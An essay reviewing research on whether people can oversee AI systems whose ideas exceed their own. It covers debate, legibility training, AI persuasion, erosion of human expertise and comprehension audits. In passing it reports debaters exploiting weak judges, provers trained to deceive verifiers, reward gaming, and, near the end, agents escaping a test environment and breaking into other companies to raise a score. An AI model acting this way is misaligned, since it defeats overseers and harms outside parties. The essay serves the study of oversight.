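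One proposed reason people overestimate how well they understand a device is that they can see its parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people rarely have to explain how a lock works, so they seldom find out that they can't. By contrast, a person who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia discovers this as soon as someone asks.

Reading an AI system's explanation could produce the same illusion, because each sentence makes sense and the reader never has to connect them. This is an extrapolation, since Rozenblit and Keil didn't study AI and their participants were judging knowledge they thought they already had. It still suggests a simple check, in which the overseer closes the explanation and writes out why the answer is right. Failing would be informative, but passing wouldn't prove understanding, because participants in the wheel experiment could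 relay correct theories and still do badly at predicting which wheel would win.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it when an opponent pointed it out.

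In the best-known success, Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about short stories. The debaters could quote from the story, which the judges could not read. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

These judges had the concepts they needed and lacked only information from the text. If the question is whether the captain lied to the crew, and one debater quotes the line in which he does, the judge understands the quotation at once. The result shows that debate can bring out the relevant part of a text the judge hasn't read, but not that it can teach the judge an idea.

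Debate's advantage shrank when no text was hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used weaker AI models as judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate in that study consistently beat letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

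*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler arrangement with 192 people. The questions were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge, and the AI model got 75% of them right. Everyone could talk to the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants could check the model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

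Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded largely by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so with a superhuman system it reduces to accepting the model's answers.

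The latest human trial is more encouraging. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of an AI model debated in three short turns each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

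The comparison with a single adviser matters because an ordinary explanation is closer to that than to a debate. But 57.6% is not much better than chance. A panel of judges with differently weighted votes did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Transfer to new questions would distinguish understanding from remembering who won, so whether the judges gained understanding remains open.

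Most of these judges, too, lacked information rather than concepts. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed can correct that mistake after one sentence about Concorde. Some of the questions about mirror life may have required an unfamiliar concept, but the trial didn't separate them from the rest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed claims about COVID-19, the obstacle was the judges' strong prior opinions. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

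Replacing people with weaker AI judges doesn't reliably help. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but seemed to lower another's, from 85.3% to 78.9%. Developers can use debate to train models by rewarding whichever debater convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments of this kind. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training left a model less prone to game its reward than a standard method did.

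*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. All four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Training models to give legible answers

Debate adds an opponent without changing the explanations themselves. Another approach is to train the model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics problems in what they called a prover–verifier game.

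A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The wrong solutions showed the researchers where the verifier was weak. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the process.

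As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones, although the prover was trained only to satisfy a small model. The same process therefore made explanations clearer or mistakes harder to spot, depending on the prover's goal. A model trained only for correctness solved more problems than one also trained for legibility.

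The method addresses one cause of unreadable AI proofs, training that rewards only correctness. But the readers in this experiment already had the information and concepts they needed, and all of them could have solved a grade-school problem given a few more minutes. A small verifier could in theory stand in for a reader who lacks a concept, and the prover might then learn to avoid the concept or explain it. Nobody knows whether that would work for an idea that can't be reduced to simpler ones, and a prover trained to convince might more easily learn to use a familiar word that doesn't quite fit.

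### Being convinced

All of these methods rely on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people reliably do. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's minds in text conversations, mostly about British policy issues.

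The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans. They shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the models also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

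The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

People could barely tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims they had heard (0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

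An overseer who feels convinced and well informed after a long explanation has little evidence of having understood it, because they would probably feel much the same if a good part of it were false. Asking the AI for more detail could make this worse if each new claim adds to their conviction and nobody checks it.

The comparison with oversight has limits. Most of these conversations were about opinions, such as whether a policy is a good idea, and the participants had no reason to be suspicious, while an engineer reviewing a safety case expects to find mistakes and can look things up. The AI models had also been told to persuade, whereas the only goal of a system's explanation of its decision might be clarity.

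That last difference may matter less than it seems. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of other models' answers. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with an ordinary, plausible explanation than when they came with none. Explanations written specifically to persuade had no greater effect. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" once they saw a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer.

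These judges were machines, and two of the 14 became stricter, so the result may not carry over to people. But it is relevant to the increasingly common practice of having one AI model review another's work before a person sees it. If the reviewing model reads the explanation along with the answer, the same plausible mistake could get past both the reviewing model and the person.

Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A voter has time to drift back to an earlier opinion before an election, but an overseer who approves a system's action usually does so within minutes of reading the explanation, when its effect is strongest.

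## Evidence of lost knowledge and lost skill

An overseer's best protection against a persuasive but wrong explanation is their own knowledge of the subject, which they have to maintain. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that stops investing in a field may later be unable to follow it. Individual experts also lose skill without practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work they are now handing to it. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

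If so, oversight could weaken as AI improves, even if the rules and staff stay the same. The article offers no new data on this. The trials that provide data lasted only from an hour to a few months. Older cases cover much longer periods, but they make it harder to tell what people lost and why.

### Judgement that designers pass on in person

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that people could in one sense uninvent nuclear weapons. The physics would survive in textbooks, but designers also rely on judgement that they pass on in person. If one generation of designers had no successors, a later one would have to reinvent part of the craft.

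Their account, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. They had the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still needed judgement to know which results to trust. An overseer of an AI system needs much the same skill. One designer tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

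New nuclear weapons designers learned by working beside senior ones. They took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research, reports that by the mid-1990s there were at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

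The interviewees had an interest in stressing judgement. Some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and saying that their craft couldn't be written down also helped justify keeping them employed. They had also worked on the most sophisticated designs, where judgement matters most. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems. The study also predicts a loss without observing one, since the laboratories never stopped work for as long as a generation.

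### Remaking Fogbank

The same laboratories and factories did stop making one material, Fogbank, a classified substance used in some American warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The factory had kept few records in the 1980s, almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

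The agency saw the danger early and planned two years of trial production in a new building. The building opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. A crash programme failed to solve them in time, and the agency completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

Overconfidence contributed. In 2000 the agency considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make. It dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again. In a review of an earlier programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

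GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went on solving the production problems, while $23 million went on developing the substitute after all and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby. GAO blamed poor management for much of the trouble, noting that the delay in opening the building almost exactly matched the delay to the programme.

In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied forgetting the recipe but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center read the audit as evidence of mismanagement rather than missing expertise. All sides had something at stake, because supporters of new warheads were citing lost skills as a reason to build them. The two explanations are compatible,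 since the agency had to relearn the process because people had left, and it managed the relearning badly.

A 2009 Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, traced the production problem to an impurity that the old process had left in and the modern one removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge. Better records might not have helped, since people don't write down details they think are irrelevant. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* takes the same article as proof that the agency only needed to make a proper effort. The outcome supports that reading, but the effort included discovering that the impurity mattered, which no one had known before.

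The same audit describes a more direct failure of oversight in a separate programme to refurbish a bomb. The Air Force was supposed to review the agency's design and testing, but according to Air Force officials, the officer responsible lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. The Air Force therefore didn't object that tests were missing until most of the testing was over and production was about to start.

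### A model of skill loss in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that its people then gradually lost some of their most complex skills because too few of them remained to learn from one another. One site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool and didn't eat fish, while people across the strait had hundreds more tools, including nets and fishing spears.

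In Henrich's model, every learner copies the most skilled person they can find. Most end up worse than that person, because copying is hard, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Let α be the typical shortfall, β the spread in how well learners do, and N the number of learners. From one generation to the next:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term lowers skill, and the second raises it because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577), so each extra unit of α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

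Suppose β is 1 and the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, which is Henrich's rough figure for Tasmania. A fairly easy skill (α = 6) keeps improving, but its gain per generation drops from 2.9 to 1.3. A harder skill (α = 8) goes from improving by 0.9 per generation to declining by 0.7. The model therefore predicts that a shrinking community will lose its hardest skills first and may still get better at simple ones. Henrich points out that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished.

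Archaeologists dispute that Tasmanians suffered a harmful loss of skill. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that Tasmanians' tools met their needs, and that skills more probably disappeared because people changed how they got their food. A review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* notes that Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but later made more complex things, such as clothes and canoes. It is even uncertain whether Tasmanians once fished, since the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

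Henrich answers the argument from changed needs by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego. The Fuegian peoples lived in a colder place with similar food, and they had fishing nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it harder to attribute the Tasmanian pattern to climate, but the two places differed in many other ways.

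*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) shows that the model's result depends on whom learners copy. If they copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, group size makes no difference. Henrich had shown that some learning from parents merely slows the process, but his model still required the rest to come from the best performer. Studies of small societies suggest that people learn mostly from parents and, later, from a variety of others. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group can make up for losing its most gifted members by practising more. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

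Tests of the general idea have given mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Mark Collard, later a critic of Henrich's model, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more varied and complex tools. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's work, perhaps because more examples were too much to keep in mind.

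Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small groups lose skills. The model is still useful for understanding how a profession's size affects its ability to preserve skills. A hundred reviewers of AI systems will preserve a difficult skill better than ten only if newcomers can tell which reviewers are good, a condition that also mattered in Brinkmann and colleagues' simulations.

### Doctors who worked with AI

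The most-discussed measurement of skill loss among AI users comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to highlight possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the tool. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

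Before AI assistance was introduced, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, still working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is large enough to worry patients, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from the second period, with or without AI, and 795 from the first, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Something else does seem to have changed, because even with the AI's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the unaided rate before the tool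 arrived. Either the doctors had declined by more than the tool could make up for, or adenomas had become rarer or harder to find.

A clinic could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI for several months and then testing everyone unaided. It could also check whether the doctors who had used AI the most declined the most.

### Programmers and students

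Randomised trials avoid the problem of changing patients, but most so far have tested whether people learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone reviewing an AI's code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. So these programmers learned less for almost no gain in speed, although today's far more capable coding agents would save much more time.

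Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code for them generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked only about concepts scored 65% or more. But the programmers chose their own approach, and the ones who asked good questions may have been more interested or more able to begin with. The subgroups were also tiny. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last, and nobody in it lost a skill they had before.

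The effects inside companies are less well documented. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether developers understand their own work. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam is describing lost practice, and nobody has tested how it has affected the researchers' skill.

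A larger trial suggests that the result can depend on the design of the AI tool. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In practice sessions, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot, some used a version that replaced answers with hints prepared with teachers, and some had only their books.

| | Practice score compared with books only | Later exam without AI |
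|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Pupils given hints avoided the harm but, despite their very high practice scores, did no better on the exam than pupils who used books. A manager who judged reviewers by their work with AI would therefore have almost no idea what they could do without it.

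In at least one trial, people learned more with AI. In *Learning not Cheating* (Lira et al., 2025), adults practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who used the tool put in less effort but wrote better letters in a later test without it, and in a repeat of the experiment they were still ahead a day later. People who only saw an example written by AI did about as well, so the tool's users probably learned from seeing good examples. Examples may work best when a beginner can see what makes them good. A cover letter shows most of what a beginner needs to copy, but a finished program doesn't show how its author found the errors.

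Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The players studied with the programs but then had to play without them. Doctors and programmers who use AI on the job don't have to work without it later, so they have less reason to make sure they still can.

### Trainees who never get the practice

An organisation can also lose a skill while its current experts still have it, if beginners stop getting the work that would make them experts. Matthew Beane observed this in surgery. *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on his two years of fieldwork comparing robotic and traditional operations at five sites, and on interviews about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

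In a traditional open operation, the surgeon needs an assistant, so a trainee takes part from the start and does more as they improve. With a surgical robot, one person controls all the main instruments from a console. The senior surgeon needs little help, and letting a trainee take over makes the operation slower and riskier. Trainees have therefore spent much of their time watching.

Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. They did so by methods their profession discouraged, including specialising in robotic surgery early at the expense of general training, rehearsing with videos and simulators, and operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning". It meant that undersupervised beginners sometimes operated on patients.

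These robots were not AI, because a surgeon controlled every movement. But they removed the beginner's share of the work, as an AI system does when it drafts the simple contracts or fixes the simple bugs that juniors used to get. Beane relied on observation and interviews and didn't compare patients' outcomes, so the study is better evidence of how training failed than of how much skill was missing. Trainees lost practice because of how hospitals organised the work around the robot, and hospitals could have given them more time at the console instead.

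People may also leave a profession or decide not to enter it. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. About 70% thought that, over the previous couple of months, they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

This matters for oversight because someone has to be able to read results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and most of the people who will be able to in 2040 are students now. But the survey measures expectations, so it doesn't show that anyone has left, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's large release of 6 October, and therefore before the Riemann proof. Those events could have discouraged more young mathematicians, or convinced some of them that there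 was much new mathematics to understand. Someone who leaves a university to check AI-generated proofs at a company would be a loss to academic mathematics but not to oversight.

### How fast skill goes, and whether it comes back

Using an AI assistant for an hour reduced what programmers learned, and the possible decline among the Polish doctors appeared within three months. Research on older kinds of automation and training covers longer periods. Arthur and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled earlier studies and found that people who hadn't practised for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than when their training ended. They lost mental skills more readily than physical ones. Most of these people had learned a task for a study, so an expert with 20 years' experience would probably decline more slowly.

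*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their manual control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their retained manual skill may therefore have led the pilots to overestimate how well they could take over. An overseer relies mainly on the cognitive skills.

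Whether and how fast people recover a skill depends on who still has it. A pilot or doctor who once had a skill can practise it again, with colleagues to correct them. But none of the AI trials described here measured recovery, so nobody knows whether the Polish doctors would have returned to 28% after a few months without the tool.

Recovering a skill takes much longer once nobody has it, and MacKenzie argues that relearning it may be no easier than learning it the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the first American atomic bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make it, even though a spy had supplied a detailed description. Part of that time went into producing fissile material, so missing skill doesn't account for the whole delay. Slow recovery would be welcome in disarmament, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility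 and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

Fogbank shows that recovery is possible. It took about eight years from the start of the programme, with a pilot plant still standing, national laboratories to help and a fixed standard for the finished material. A profession that let its reviewers go would also have to train new ones. If training took as long as it does for weapons designers, an organisation that noticed the problem today would have useful reviewers in five years and fully trained ones in ten, while AI systems can change a great deal in one year.

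AI could shorten the time it takes to relearn a lost field, because it doesn't retire, can keep complete records and can teach anyone who asks. But people who relearn a field from the system they are supposed to oversee would pick up its mistakes along with its knowledge. To notice those mistakes, they would need another source, such as older textbooks, experiments, a differently built system or a few people who had kept practising without AI.

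## Proposals for oversight when the overseer lacks the concepts

Practising old skills doesn't help an overseer with an idea that no human has had. Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with such ideas. People could learn them, show that they understand them before approving anything, rely on checks that don't require understanding them, or delay the AI's work until they have caught up.

### New words for machine concepts

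Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts instead of using the nearest existing word. For example, calling the concept behind the sentiment neuron "sentiment-M" would make researchers less likely to assume that it matches human sentiment. The new word also has to be useful. "Thing" is too broad to be informative, and a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be needed.

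A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. To train a new word, researchers add a list for it and put the word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a (new word) answer". They pair each request with one answer that shows the word's concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers until the model favours the first kind of answer. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

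Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this on Gemma, a small Google model. Two of their three new words conveyed a human idea to the model. One helped it keep its answers to a requested length, which it never did on the test questions without the word. The other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma usually gave five or seven, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The new word raised that chance sharply.

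Only the third word conveyed an idea from Gemma to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word to mean whatever distinguished the best answers from the worst. Gemma wrote effusively when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. On average, it scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The researchers learned that Gemma seems to rate rich language highly and refusals poorly, an idea they could already express in English.

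A name lets people refer to a concept, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that understanding it is a separate step. They also think the concept must be close enough to what the learner already knows, so the overseer still needs the prerequisite concepts.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. They tested each description by putting it into a request in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and brevity, the trained words moved Gemma's answers an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's own accounts, moved them 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. But the description of one word, which made Gemma use "like" far more often, produced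 less than a third of the word's effect.

This test is not enough for oversight, because it measures whether a description steers a machine, and a description can do that while misleading a person. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different Google model's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Yet no English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". A better test would ask people to predict from the description which answers the word will produce.

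None of these experiments taught a new word to people. Later work has used such words mainly to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses them as a substitute for fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses them during training to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait.

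### A model that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself gradually teach its user how it works. In "agentic interpretability", the model tracks what the user knows and finds confusing, and takes the initiative in explaining itself over a long conversation.

In the hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow, positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. The grandmasters in the earlier trial couldn't ask such questions. The overseer has to spend time on the conversation and be willing to admit confusion.

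Nobody has shown that this works for a superhuman concept. The nearest evidence comes from school lessons. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), British pupils got help from a human-supervised AI tutor, a human tutor alone, or a pre-written hint. They then answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% of the time, respectively. The AI's lead over human tutors could be due to chance, but its lead over the pre-written hint was clear. An overseer may also learn more from a conversation than from a report, at least when the material is something they are able to learn.

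Kim and colleagues say their method may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people, because it relies on the model's cooperation and may miss important behaviour. A model that knows what its user believes could also choose the false explanation the user is most likely to accept.

Honest models cause problems too. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation, so two overseers who ask different questions could come away with different accounts of the same decision. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end for other people to criticise. They also suggest altering parts of the model while it explains itself, then comparing its account with the changes. This would make it harder for a deceptive model to keep its account consistent with the evidence.

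### Setting a minimum

If the teaching fails, the overseer may not notice. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of a task that someone in a given role needs to oversee an AI's work on it. The overseer must be able to find faults in a plausible answer, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being bad at another.

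This doesn't require people to do the whole job by hand. A doctor could rely on AI for most diagnoses but would still need to be able to list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and spot a contradiction in the records. Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these skills with no AI help available. For example, a hospital could plant an error in a patient's chart, and a software company could plant a bug and ask an engineer to explain it.

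Lin and colleagues argue that oversight fails suddenly below the threshold, because the AI makes up for people's missing understanding until something unusual happens. That is plausible, but in their position paper they don't measure where the threshold lies in any job. They also list ways the tests could become a formality. Reviewers who must state their assumptions before seeing the AI's answer may type the same phrase every time, especially if their employer rewards speed.

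A strict threshold would also block good actions that people don't yet understand, such as AlphaZero's queen move. Lin and colleagues accept that some roles can't meet the threshold, and in those cases they want the institution to redesign the system, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. This protects reviewers from blame for decisions they couldn't judge, but if nobody has the concept, no suitable person can take over.

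### An audit of what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to put the idea of a minimum level of understanding into practice at AI companies. Independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the team that did it. They then call the team to a meeting of up to 90 minutes at short notice. Team members can use AI to find things in the code but not to analyse it or write their answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what the team did and why. If the team fails, the company disciplines nobody but pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

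Their worked example is fictional; an AI model drafted it and the researchers edited it. In it, a five-person team has built a program that tries many ways of adjusting a model, scores each version on accuracy, standard tests and safety, and automatically sends the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The auditors choose this program because the team's output has tripled while reviewers' comments per line have fallen.

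The team leader explains the design well and gives a good reason for combining the scores. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the program excludes it. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds in the code that the program instead replaces each missing score with the median of the completed runs. A version that crashed before its safety test would therefore get the median safety score, and could outrank versions that had taken the test. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and nobody knows.

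The team fails, so it has to find out whether any unfinished version reached other teams, correct the program, and show the auditors that it now understands how the program works. Its first answers were good, and only a follow-up question exposed the gap in its understanding, so a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed it.

Three people attended, so a 90-minute meeting would take 4.5 hours of staff time, plus time for repairs. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the staff time to train the auditors and give them access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. The audits would take little time from the company's researchers, but the auditors must be as qualified as the people they question, and such experts are scarce.

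If a share p of all projects would fail and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 22 random audits, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 90% if one project in ten would fail, but only 20% if one in a hundred would. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single badly understood project. Auditors can improve their chances by looking for warning signs, as they did in the example.

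No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in 2,135 public AI software projects to show that human attention is declining. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines were 64% below the early 2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use and 54% below it for the rest. Fewer comments could mean that the code needed less criticism, so the decline is only suggestive evidence that people understood less.

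Passing an audit also doesn't mean the research is right. In a second fictional example, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify discarding the first run but describes clearly what happened, so the team passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

The audit's main weakness for an overseer who lacks the concepts is that it leaves out the hardest part. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry already understands. They argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before its ideas do, so it makes sense to deal with volume first. If a project depended on an idea that no human had, the auditors might be unable to tell a correct explanation from a confident mistake. They could still ask the team to predict what the system would do in new cases and then run those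 cases.

### Checks that don't need the concept

A formal specification states exactly what a result must satisfy, so that a program can check it. The overseer has to understand the requirement but not the solution, as when Lean checks a mathematical proof. This is enough to approve a result only if people can define success completely in advance. If a city required only that its traffic lights never show green in two crossing directions at once, an AI could meet that requirement by keeping every light red forever.

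Outcome tests require even less of the overseer, who tries the AI's suggestion and sees what happens. A delivery company can use a new route for a week, measure the fuel and go back to the old route if the new one uses more, without learning why one uses less than the other. Such tests suit decisions whose results are quick, measurable and reversible.

Judging AI agents by their test scores can also reward the wrong behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An overseer who saw only the score would have rated the agents more highly for this. The overseer also has to see how the system got its result, or at least watch for harm outside the test.

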